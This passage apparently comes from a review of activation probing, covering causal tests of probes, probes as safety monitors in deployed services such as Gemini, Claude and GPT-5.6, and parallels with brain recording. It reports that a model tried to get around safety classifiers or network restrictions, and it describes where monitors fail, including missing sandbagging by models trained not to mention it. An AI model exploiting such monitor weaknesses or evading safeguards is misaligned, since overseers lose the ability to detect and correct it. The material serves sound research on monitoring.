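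Both patterns appeared in the trained networks. On brackets, removing one direction cost the transformer close to a third of its accuracy, while the information remained fully readable. On parity and permutations, the loss was between 0% and 4.9%. (The paper's appendix also lists losses of 19% and 32% for two parity cases, so the size of this effect is less certain than the refitting result.)

Jiang concludes that neither a large loss nor a small one shows whether the model needed the information. This is clearly right for a small loss, but a large loss seems more informative, because it shows that later layers used something along the removed direction. Jiang's controls support this, since removing random directions along which activations varied about as much caused a loss of at most 0.4%. But a large loss doesn't show that the network needed the property the probe was trained on, because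 the property may exist elsewhere in the layer and other features may share the direction.

For a stricter test, Jiang used an existing method, *iterative nullspace projection*. It removes the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or 100 directions have been removed. Deleting many directions can damage a network whatever they represent, so Jiang compared the result with deleting the same number of random ones. The table shows the averages for the transformers, with losses given as shares of the accuracy above chance.

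| Task | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Chance | Network's loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 96 | 66% | 50% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Permutations | 96 | 19% | 17% | 97% | 4% |
| Brackets | 100 | 31% | 9% | 93% | 59% |

On brackets, removing 100 random directions was very destructive, so the fairer comparison is at 32 directions, where the loss was 83%, compared with 4% for random directions. The clearest reversal was on parity and permutations, where removing one direction had suggested that the networks hardly used the information, but removing the whole set destroyed most of their performance.

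This is strong evidence against the single-direction test, but weaker evidence about what networks do with the concepts researchers usually probe for. In all three tasks, the probed property was the answer the network had learned to give. For parity and permutations, Jiang mostly removed it after the last layer, just before the output, where accuracy would be expected to fall. In most of the runs, the property was still partly readable after 100 directions had been removed, which was the limit. By the logic of the (y, y) example, such a result shows only that the network needed the removed directions, which is all Jiang claims.

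One Mamba network trained on parity gave the opposite result. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe was at chance, but the network performed as well as before. The network probably still needed the information at that layer, because only the final steps of the calculation came later. The information had probably survived in a nonlinear form, since iterative projection removes only what a linear probe can read.

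Results were similar in larger models, although the removal was less complete. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on parity. Removing up to 256 of their 768 dimensions reduced performance by 71% in Pythia and 89% in Mamba, compared with 2% and 1% for random directions. These reductions varied widely between training runs.

The probes were also most accurate at a different layer from the one where removing their direction did the most harm. On brackets, both models' probes were most accurate after the last layer, at about 99%. Removing the direction there reduced Pythia's performance by 19% and Mamba's by 0.7%. Four layers earlier, the reductions were 30% and 46%. A researcher who ran the causal test only at the layer with the most accurate probe could easily conclude that Mamba doesn't use the information.

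Two technical errors can also produce a false zero. Researchers often rescale every unit to the same variance before training a probe. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale can then give a direction along which the activations hardly vary, so removing it changes little. The other error is training the probe on different values from those the intervention changes. For Pythia models, a standard software option returns the last layer's activations after the final normalisation, but a typical intervention changes them before it.

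### What an intervention can and can't settle

Passive reading can't by itself show that a model uses the information, because it leaves the model undisturbed. Suppose two networks have the same weights up to layer 12, but only one uses the cat direction in later layers. Their layer 12 activations are identical for every input, so no analysis of those recordings can tell the networks apart. Changing the activations along the cat direction can, because only one network's output will change. However, the altered activations may be ones that the network never produces by itself.

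Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the activations of two units always stay within 1 of the origin. A researcher takes unit 1's value from a run at (1, 0) and patches it into a run at (0, 1). Each value is normal on its own, but the result, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the origin.

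This can produce a misleading experiment. Suppose a later unit activates only when the two values sum to more than 1.5. On ordinary inputs their sum never exceeds 1.41, so the unit stays inactive, but the patch raises the sum to 2 and activates it. If the unit then shifts the answer in the direction the researcher predicted, the experiment confirms the prediction through a pathway that the network never normally uses.

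Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations for three common methods, including patching along a difference of means and inserting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. All three moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution. Such shifts aren't always a problem. In the "meow" network, for example, no change along the tense direction can affect the output, so it doesn't undermine a claim about cats. A shift is harmful when it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure.

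It is unclear how often harmful cases occur in practice. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, but Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes this disagreement and tests methods for detecting such cases against examples where the right answer is known.

Removing a direction has the same weakness. It sets the reading along that direction to zero, which is normal if the reading is usually zero for texts without cats. But if the reading is 5 for those texts and 7 for texts about cats, no text would produce a zero. Replacing the component with its average, 6, changes the activation less.

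### Six levels of claims about a feature

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by the evidence they need:

| Level | What the claim says |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activations |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder, such as a linear one, reads the feature to within a stated error |
| 3. Identification | Researchers have recovered the feature's own direction from the activations |
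| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the effects of changes that it was not fitted to |

"Representation" has a weaker meaning here than at the start of this section, because a flexible decoder that computes the property itself still satisfies level 1. An accurate linear probe satisfies level 2 but not necessarily level 3, since its weights may partly serve to cancel noise.

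A result that meets one level does not necessarily meet the levels below it. A reconstruction can preserve a model's behaviour (level 4) but fail level 6 because it produces that behaviour by a different calculation. Level 5 requires a change in behaviour to come through the claimed pathway, so a patch that works by activating a dormant unit would fail it even if the model's answer changed exactly as predicted.

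How much evidence a researcher needs depends on what the reading is for. She needs level 5 evidence to claim that a model refused a request because it recognised a test. A monitor that flags dangerous requests can work with level 2 evidence, since it only has to classify the request correctly, whether or not the model uses the same information.

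## How well do probes work as monitors of deployed models?

The best probes separate harmful from harmless conversations about as well as a medium-sized language model that reads the text, and they need almost no extra computation. They do less well when false alarms have to be very rare, as in a service with millions of users. The companies that have described their monitors therefore mostly use probes to choose which conversations to send to a check that uses more computation. It is less clear how much probes detect that isn't already visible in the text.

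### A test on unfamiliar conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to detect high-stakes conversations using texts generated by GPT-4o, then tested them on 6,461 texts from six existing datasets. These included doctors' notes, texts about mental health and conversations in which a model uses software tools. This is a fairer test than using generated texts left out of training, because a deployed probe will also be used on texts unlike its training data.

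The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 across the six datasets. They did better than Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, which the researchers prompted to judge whether a text was high-stakes. Prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better than the probes, as did a copy of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for the task. The probes added about a million times less computation than language-model monitors with similar scores.

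The probes look weaker at a strict threshold. With the threshold set so that 1% of low-stakes texts cause a false alarm, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes texts and the best language model caught 55%. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.91 means that the class means are only 1.9 standard deviations apart (d′ = 1.9). The threshold for 1% false alarms is 2.3 standard deviations above the low-stakes mean, which is higher than the average high-stakes score, so we would expect the probe to catch about a third of the high-stakes texts. Catching 90% at the same threshold requires a d′ of 3.6, or an AUROC of 0.995.

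Training a probe on examples from the setting where it will be used helps a lot. Adding 32 labelled texts from the same sources as the test datasets clearly improved the probes, and with more, they outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers didn't give the fine-tuned language models the same extra training, so we don't know whether they would have improved as much.

GPT-4o also labelled the test texts, and the researchers discarded any that it rated as ambiguous. Human labels agreed well with GPT-4o's, but leaving out borderline cases probably made the test easier than monitoring real traffic. Some wording from the training data also misled the probes. A phrase like "minor wound" could lower the score of a high-stakes conversation.

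### Why most alarms can be false

Half the texts in that test were high-stakes. In a real service, the conversations a monitor is meant to detect may be one in several thousand, so a larger share of its alarms would be false at the same error rates.

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is bad, and that a probe catches 90% of bad conversations and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. A million conversations contain 100 bad ones, of which the probe catches 90. The other 999,900 are harmless, and the probe flags 9,999 of them. So only 90 of 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real.

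The same result follows from multiplying odds:

odds that an alarm is real = (bad / harmless) × (detection rate / false alarm rate) = (1 / 9,999) × (0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 0.009

A conversation that sets off an alarm is 90 times more likely to be bad than one picked at random, but bad conversations are so rare that the alarm is still almost certainly false.

One in 10,000 is a realistic rate for some kinds of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol (about one in 11,600) would violate the company's harassment policy. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, in internal use, tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions at a rate below one in 10,000.

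### What a second check changes

Suppose that a language model reads only the conversations the probe flagged and, like the probe, catches 90% of bad conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones. A second flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is bad by another 90, to about 0.81, so 45% of the final alarms are real. This assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes, but if the probe flags a harmless question about computer security, the language model may well flag it too.

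The table shows several arrangements for a million conversations. In the fourth row, the language model also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless conversations that the probe flags. In the last row, the probe has a lower threshold. If its scores are normally distributed, it catches 99% of bad conversations at that threshold and flags 10% of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Conversations the language model reads | Bad ones caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
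|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Language model alone | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both, independent mistakes | 10,089 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Both, similar mistakes | 10,089 | 81 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Both, independent mistakes, lower probe threshold | 100,089 | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |

The combination in the third row sends about 1% of the traffic to the language model and removes 99% of the false alarms. But it misses more bad conversations than either monitor alone, because both have to flag a conversation. Lowering the probe's threshold recovers most of these, but the language model then has to read ten times as much and lets through ten times as many false alarms.

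The mistakes of two real monitors are probably partly correlated. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging a probe's score with a language model's score improved the results even when the language model was the weaker monitor, which suggests that their mistakes differ at least in part. Using the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B only on the 40% of texts with the least certain probe scores, and the probe alone on the rest, worked as well as using that model on all the texts.

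Their rule of rechecking the texts that score closest to the median would not work in a real service. It makes sense when half the texts are high-stakes, but when one in 10,000 is bad, the median text is harmless, so a deployed system has to send the high-scoring texts to the second check instead.

### Very long prompts in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found other problems that can arise when probes move from the laboratory to a real service. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Nearly all the training prompts were short, because storing activations for long ones takes a lot of space. Users can send Gemini up to about a million tokens, so the researchers also tested the probes on very long prompts of mostly computer code, some with a harmful request among the code.

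The last column is a weighted average of error rates on nine test sets, with false alarms on ordinary prompts given the most weight.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
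| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention probe with rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Averaging over tokens failed, as expected when a short request is buried in a long text, and the ordinary attention probe failed in much the same way. In these results, the attention probe missed most of the attacks and raised no false alarms on ordinary long prompts, although Kramár and colleagues describe its problem with long texts as too many false alarms. Rules based on a maximum found nearly all the attacks but raised many more false alarms.

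Two remedies worked. One was to train the attention probe on long prompts as well, which made training 22 times as expensive. The other was to keep training on short prompts but use a design that works better on long ones, such as attention within short windows. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers kept two, both of which resembled MultiMax, although the search had started from an ordinary attention probe.

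Probe design affected error much more than random variation between training runs did. With typical random starting values, the best design had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the averaged linear probe. Training each probe 100 times and keeping the run that did best on validation data typically reduced the error by only 0.3 percentage points.

No monitor was best on every test set, even with a better probe design. The probe that the researchers selected for further tests (attention with rolling means) missed 26% of the attacks in conversations with several turns, even though the training data included such conversations. Prompted Flash missed 14%. But the probe gave fewer false alarms than Flash on short, harmless questions about security, such as how a well-known data breach had happened (7% against 14%).

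In the paper's main results, prompted Flash and Pro have a lower error than any probe, although the paper claims at one point that its best probe outperforms all the language models. The margins of error are wide, so it is safer to say that the best probes came close to these models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower error than using either alone. The probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash. One combination beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though most differences between settings were within the margin of error. Flash was also a better second check than the larger and more expensive Pro.

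These findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, but the error rates were measured on test sets, not the live service. The study also covers only user inputs, so it doesn't show how well a probe would classify Gemini's answers. More generally, a probe's accuracy may fall when inputs or training work against it.

### Monitors in use in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have also added probes to their products. In 2025, Anthropic reported that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that grew out of such work. Its first stage uses little compute and screens every exchange, and a classifier that uses more compute examines only the suspicious ones. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the first stage can have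 more false alarms because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

The system costs a fortieth as much to run as a single classifier that examines every exchange in full, and it refuses 0.05% of real traffic. According to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and the final decision gives the probe's score slightly more weight than the second classifier's. Fewer than one flagged exchange in a hundred therefore ends in a refusal.

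Even so, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million exchanges. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most 100 of those refusals could be correct. The true share of harmful exchanges may be quite different, but the refusal rate alone doesn't show how often the system is right. The rate also describes the whole system, so it is weak evidence of the probe's accuracy.

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with two of its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, in July 2026. The system card says that they cover sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, lists detecting cyber abuse among their purposes. The security company NeuralTrust says that when a classifier raises an alarm, the service pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. For most users, a false alarm would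 then mean a short delay. NeuralTrust also describes a two-stage cybersecurity monitor in Claude Opus 5, in which a probe screens all traffic and a language model examines whatever the probe flags.

### Asking a question before reading

A probe normally reads the activations a model produces while doing its own task. *Prompted probing* first asks the model about the property being monitored. To check the text "Bob punches Joe" for violence, Tillman and Mossing gave GPT-4o the text followed by a question about whether it contained violence. They then recorded the residual stream at the last token before the answer, about three quarters of the way through the model, and trained a linear probe on it. They suspect that the question causes the model to gather the relevant information at that position.

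The researchers compared prompted probing with ordinary probes and with the model's own yes-or-no answer. The tasks included detecting harassment and violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages and recognising GPT-4o's wrong answers to difficult factual questions. Prompted probing needed the fewest labelled examples. Its advantage over an ordinary last-token probe was largest when examples were scarce, and it held up well when trained on English and tested on other languages. The model's own answer was also a strong monitor, but every kind of probe could beat it with enough examples.

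McKenzie and colleagues' probes, by contrast, beat their best prompted model only after training on examples from the same sources as the test datasets. They point out that Tillman and Mossing's test texts were closer to the training texts, and that they had tuned their own prompts much more. Tillman and Mossing say that better prompts, or letting the model reason before it answers, might have made prompting stronger. They also mention informally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matches or slightly beats their best method.

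Prompted probing takes far more computation than an ordinary probe because the model has to process the text again in a separate run, with a question added. Putting the question after the text saves computation when there are several properties to check. With a text of 1,000 tokens and ten questions of 30 tokens each, the model can process the text once and then each question, for a total of 1,300 tokens. If each question came first, the model would have to process the text ten times, for a total of 10,300 tokens. Even with the questions last, prompted probing takes more computation than the model's first reading of the conversation, so it suits a second check better than a first one.

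### What do the activations add to the text?

If a probe only detects what a reader could see in the text, its main advantage is that it takes little compute. It would be much more valuable if it detected what the text doesn't show, because it might then reveal that a model is hiding something.

The wrong answers in Tillman and Mossing's study look like a case of this kind. The wording of a wrong answer to an obscure question gives few clues that it is wrong, and all their probes recognised errors much better than the model's own yes-or-no answer did. However, Tillman and Mossing kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all five attempts or incorrectly in all five. A probe could therefore have done well by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything about a particular answer.

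*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for three behaviours: deliberately doing badly on a task (sandbagging), telling users what they want to hear, and bias. In many tests of such probes, the text itself reveals the behaviour, for instance because the instructions ask for it or the model mentions it while reasoning. Filtering out the tokens with this evidence reduced the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

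The study also tested probes on models trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. The AUROC fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered tests to 0.58 for bias, and from 0.89 to 0.51, practically chance, for sandbagging. Some of the drop could come from comparing different models, but the sandbagging probe gave no useful warning in the case where an activation monitor would be needed most.

Another ICML paper, *The Illusion of Intent* (2026), reports an even larger drop. Probes for malicious intent had an AUROC of 1.0, which fell below 0.10 when the most telling words were removed from the prompts. The paper concludes that the probes relied on those words. That is probably right, but a probe that had only lost its evidence would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probes nearly always rated harmless prompts as more malicious than the malicious ones, so something in the altered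 prompts still separated the two classes. Removing the words may have introduced a new cue.

The layout of a prompt can mislead a probe in the same way. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test. The probes responded mostly to the standard layout that test questions often have, and they failed to generalise across free-text prompts.

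Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, studied how much a monitor gains from the activations of the original run, compared with activations from running the same model on a similar text. They used stories in which someone asks whether they behaved badly. The user adds a hint about the preferred answer, and the model chooses between two answers without writing out any reasoning. The researchers kept the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer. The monitor had to tell whether the model would have answered differently without the hint, which the researchers knew from a separate run.

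Their monitors were more powerful than linear probes. Each was a small set of extra weights that activated only after the conversation ended and could use the stored results from every earlier position. The researchers trained separate monitors on the original run and on three altered ones: one in which another model had lightly paraphrased the story, one with the same wording but the whole conversation inside a single message, and one with an added instruction saying that this was a replay. The table gives the AUROC for predicting what happened in the original run, with simpler baselines in the last two rows.

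| Source of the prediction | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same words in a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same words with an added instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased story | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Asking the model, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

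The original run gave the best results for every model, but it never beat the best altered run by more than 0.014. The model's confidence alone also gave good results. If the model only slightly preferred the hinted answer, it would probably have given the other answer without the hint.

The small lead is encouraging for replaying conversations, since a run with somewhat different surroundings provided nearly all the useful information. But every altered run also produced activations in the same model, so the result doesn't show that activations add little information beyond the text. Testing that would have required training a separate model on the text alone. The researchers cite other recent studies that made such comparisons and found no consistent benefit from activations.

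The original activations helped most when paraphrasing the story changed the answer the model would have given without the hint. Every method did worse on these cases, and the AUROC of the confidence measure was up to 0.275 lower than on the rest. Oldfield and colleagues found that monitors trained on the original run still had the highest average score for all four models, often with a clearly larger lead. An overall AUROC can therefore hide the benefit of the exact activations unless the test set includes enough of these cases.

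## Which comparisons with recording from brains hold, and which break down?

Researchers who study artificial networks borrowed noise correlations, Fisher information and the warning against reading a probe's weights as patterns from neuroscience. This makes sense, because neuroscientists have spent decades trying to explain behaviour from the activity of neurons. But unlike people who study artificial networks, neuroscientists record a small sample of neurons through instruments that add noise, and they often can't tell which neuron a signal came from. Some of what they have learned is therefore about coping with their instruments rather than about neural systems in general.

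### How to record from a neuron

A neuron sends signals as *spikes*, jumps in voltage that last about two milliseconds. An electrode in the nearby tissue picks up a much weaker version of each spike. As Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues explain in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013), a neuron right beside the electrode produces a signal of 0.1 to 1 millivolt, which shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every 28 micrometres (µm) of distance. Other neurons and heat in the electrode add a background of 10 to 20 microvolts. If the largest spikes are 100 times stronger than the background, the electrode can detect neurons up to

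28 µm × ln(100) ≈ 130 µm

away. A tenfold better signal would extend this range only to about 190 µm.

In mouse cortex, about 800 neurons lie within 130 µm of an electrode, so its signal contains spikes from many of them. *Spike sorting* means trying to work out which neuron produced each spike. Software detects the spikes, groups the ones that look alike, and treats each group as one neuron. Several recording sites close together make this easier because a neuron's spike is largest at the site nearest to it. Tetrodes, bundles of four fine wires, can separate up to about 20 neurons this way. If a group contains spikes from several neurons that the software can't separate, researchers call it *multi-unit activity*.

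Neuropixels probes, used in thousands of laboratories, have 960 recording sites on a silicon needle 70 µm wide and 20 µm thick, and can record from 384 of them at once. *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes* (Steinmetz, Koch and colleagues, 2018) reports that one neuron's spikes often appear on more than a dozen sites. Even so, spike sorting, which assigns each spike to a neuron, can merge two neurons into one or miss some of a neuron's spikes, and it can make more errors when the brain moves. In 2018, every sorting program still needed a person to check its results.

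In optical imaging, researchers give neurons a fluorescent protein that brightens when the neurons are active, then watch them through a microscope. This shows where each neuron is and can cover far more neurons than electrodes do, such as the 50,000 in mouse visual cortex mentioned earlier. But it is slower than recording with electrodes. The usual proteins respond to calcium, and in 2013 they couldn't separate spikes that came faster than 50 to 100 per second. Brain tissue also scatters visible light within a few hundred micrometres. Infrared light allows imaging a little deeper than a millimetre, which still leaves out most of a mouse's brain.

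### What physics allows

Marblestone and colleagues worked out what it would take to record all 75 million neurons in a mouse's brain a thousand times per second. They assumed the equipment could take up no more than 1% of the brain's volume and warm it by no more than 2 °C, though they called these limits first approximations.

The number of electrodes depends on how many neurons the software can separate at each one. The last column of this table uses the volume formula, in which each electrode has its own 4 mm wire.

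| Neurons separated per electrode | Electrodes needed | Largest wire radius |
|---|---|---|
| All those in range (about 800) | 130,000 | 1.6 µm |
| 100 | 750,000 | 0.7 µm |
| 10 | 7.5 million | 0.2 µm |

Ten neurons per electrode was optimistic for the software of the time, and Marblestone and colleagues roughly estimate that no software could manage more than 100. A neuron that produces five spikes per second, each lasting two milliseconds, is active 1% of the time. With 100 such neurons near an electrode, an average of one is spiking at any given moment, so overlaps become too common to avoid. Manufacturers can make wires this thin, so volume alone doesn't rule out recording a whole mouse brain, though inserting millions of wires would be a separate problem.

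Heat is a harder limit for optical methods. Deep imaging usually uses very short laser pulses, and each neuron needs at least one pulse per frame. With 100 million neurons (the paper rounds up), 1,000 frames per second and 0.1 nanojoules per pulse, the laser would deliver 10 watts, but the 2 °C limit allows only about 0.04 watts.

Magnetic resonance imaging doesn't require surgery, but the physics of water limits its resolution to about 40 µm in space and about 100 milliseconds in time. Mouse cortex has on average one neuron in every cube 22 µm wide.

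Copying activations has no comparable limits. Recording everything slows a model down, but a researcher who needs it all can simply wait.

### How much of a brain researchers have recorded

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) combined recordings from 12 laboratories. Neuropixels probes were inserted 699 times in 139 mice, covering 279 brain areas, while the mice turned a small wheel to move a picture to the centre of a screen. Spike sorting produced 621,733 units, an average of 889 per insertion. These include multi-unit activity, although the abstract uses "neurons" for all of them. After strict quality checks, 75,708 well-isolated neurons remained, or 12% of the units.

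Even this figure is much larger than the number recorded at any one time. Most recordings used two probes, and a probe yielded 108 well-isolated neurons on average, so a typical session had a little over 200. The full set was pooled from 139 brains and equals about a thousandth of the neurons in a single one.

The number of neurons that can be recorded at once is still growing. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) used two new probes at once, each with 1,536 channels. The recordings averaged 1,139 sorted neurons per session (about one in 66,000 of those in a mouse's brain), compared with 285 when the analysis kept only as many channels as a standard probe has. Decoding of a mouse's tongue and jaw movements improved with more neurons. The gain was smaller for variables that were already hard to decode,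 possibly because of information-limiting correlations or because a linear decoder missed part of the signal.

### Is an artificial network easier to record?

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, lists reasons why artificial networks are easier to understand than brains. The first is that a neuroscientist can record only the neurons that happen to be near the probe, while a researcher with a model's weights can record every unit on millions of inputs. But outsiders can only send prompts to some leading language models and can't record any of their activations, so in this respect they have less access to those models than neuroscientists have to a mouse's brain.

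Olah also writes that there is "no recording noise". Copying an activation adds no noise, but the activation itself can differ between runs of the same input because of rounding. Electrode noise enters between the neuron and the recording, so it doesn't reach other neurons, and averaging over many repeats reduces it. Rounding differences arise in the model's own calculation and carry into later layers. Two recordings that disagree can therefore both be exact records of slightly different runs, and averaging them may give values that occurred in neither.

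The two kinds of noise also differ in size. A spike from a neuron 100 µm away is at most 2.8 times as strong as the electrode's background noise, whereas rounding changed the activations in Khatri's tests by only about 1%. So Olah's claim is a good approximation for activations on a fixed prompt, but a poor one for text that the model generates, because rounding can change which tokens it produces.

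Repeatability is an advantage of recording from neural networks. A language model needs to process each text only once, whereas a mouse may have to see the same picture hundreds of times, so a researcher can spend the same effort on more varied texts. Other researchers can also study the same units. Olah and his collaborators all know that unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detects cars. A neuroscientist who reads about an interesting neuron can't record from it, because it belongs to one animal, and even the laboratory that found it will soon lose access to it.

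Copying activations is also far less disruptive than recording with a probe, and the hook that copies them leaves nothing behind once the researcher removes it. A probe displaces brain tissue, and scar tissue can form around it, which makes long recordings difficult. The longest Neuropixels implants that Steinmetz and colleagues mention lasted five months.

### Missing neurons and missing texts

Brain recordings pick up some neurons more readily than others. The laboratories behind the brain-wide map inserted their probes on a regular grid, so large regions contributed more neurons. Well-isolated neurons were also harder to get from some regions. Spike sorting can't find a neuron that doesn't spike during the recording, and Marblestone and colleagues note that in some brain areas, perhaps up to 90% of certain types of neuron are almost silent, for example spiking less than once every ten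 seconds.

A recording of every unit in a network's layer can still be biased by the choice of input texts. The neuron that responded to "return" only in Go code would appear inactive in a collection of texts without any Go. This bias is easier to fix than a bias in the choice of neurons, because adding texts takes little work. It is also easy to overlook, because a recording with a value for every unit appears complete.

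Brain recordings also differ in how they drift over time. A living brain moves slightly against the probe, so a neuron's spikes can shift from one recording site to the next, and sorting software may attribute them to a new neuron. The recording sites on Neuropixels probes are close enough together that software can detect this shift and correct for it. The neurons themselves also change over weeks and months.

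A network's units stay the same until a developer changes the weights, which can alter every unit suddenly and at once. Leask and Al Moubayed found that part of the resulting damage to a probe may come from a rotation or stretching of the activation space. This resembles an electrode shifting in brain tissue, because the same signals arrive in different channels. The developer knows when the weights changed, but the texts that users send can change gradually without anyone noticing, and a monitor may then become less accurate even though the network is the same.

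### What a unit's position means

After a brain recording, researchers trace the probe's path, usually with a fluorescent dye, and use a standard atlas to find which region each neuron was in. This is useful because regions differ in what they do, and one area of the human brain, for example, responds especially to faces. Averaging the activity of neighbouring neurons, as brain scans in effect do, can therefore be informative.

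In a transformer, a unit's layer and token position have a clear meaning, but its number within the layer doesn't. A researcher could shuffle the neurons in an MLP, together with their weights, and the model would compute the same function. The average of neurons 100 to 200 therefore has no particular meaning. Brain-recording methods that rely on neighbouring neurons doing similar things can't be transferred unless researchers find another way to group units, such as by how they respond.

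He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, suggest another reason why functions may be harder to locate in artificial networks than in brains. If learning in a brain depends mostly on local signals, it may produce more separate modules than the training methods used for artificial networks. Some researchers have assigned a network's units positions in three-dimensional space during training to see whether more brain-like organisation develops.

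### Does it help to know the weights?

Even a complete map of a brain's connections wouldn't show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. In an artificial network, researchers can look up every weight and know exactly how each unit combines its inputs. Olah reasonably considers this a major advantage. Researchers can therefore check a hypothesis about a unit against the weights that produce its activation, rather than relying only on correlations.

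But people can have a network's weights and still not understand them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to a compiled computer program, which contains everything the program does but in a form that people have to reverse engineer. Similarly, researchers have mapped all the neurons and connections of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues point out that the map alone didn't explain the worm's behaviour.

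The number of neurons also differs. InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every location in an image, so its early stages of vision have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain. InceptionV1's early stages have few enough that Olah could reasonably propose studying each neuron individually. A transformer also reuses its weights at every token position, but the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has about 500 times as many MLP neurons as those early stages have neurons.

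### Electrodes that mix neurons and units that mix features

An electrode picks up many neurons, and a unit in a network often responds to many features. The mathematics is similar. If neuron j produces a pattern of voltages pⱼ across the recording sites, the recording at one moment is roughly

x = Σⱼ sⱼpⱼ + noise

where sⱼ is 1 if neuron j is spiking and 0 if it isn't. This has the same form as the earlier sum of feature directions, h = Σⱼ fⱼaⱼ + ξ. In both cases, only a few of the possible sources are active at once, and software can exploit this to separate them without labels. A sparse autoencoder and a spike sorter are therefore trying to solve similar problems.

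Overlapping signals are easier to separate in spike sorting than in a neural network, because a neuron's spikes are all roughly the same size. Suppose a probe has two sites near three neurons. A spike from neuron A measures 80 microvolts at the first site and 20 at the second, a spike from B measures 20 and 80, and a spike from C measures 50 and 50. If the recording shows 100 at both sites, A and B almost certainly spiked together, since C would have had to produce a spike twice its normal size. Now suppose A, B and C are features of a text, and the two sites are units in the network. A feature can have any strength, so the same reading could come from A and B together or from C at double strength. A decoder that looks for the fewest active features would choose C, but the two activations alone aren't enough to tell whether that is correct.

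More fundamentally, spikes have a physical source that a researcher can check. Steinmetz and colleagues describe three ways to test a spike sorter, and the first two have close parallels in artificial networks:

- Researchers can simulate a recording in which they know every spike time, although the test is only as realistic as the simulation. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial activations, built from 3,200 known features, serve the same purpose.
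- Researchers can cut real spikes out of one part of a recording and add them to another part at known times. With a network, they could similarly add a known direction to real activations and see whether a sparse autoencoder finds it.
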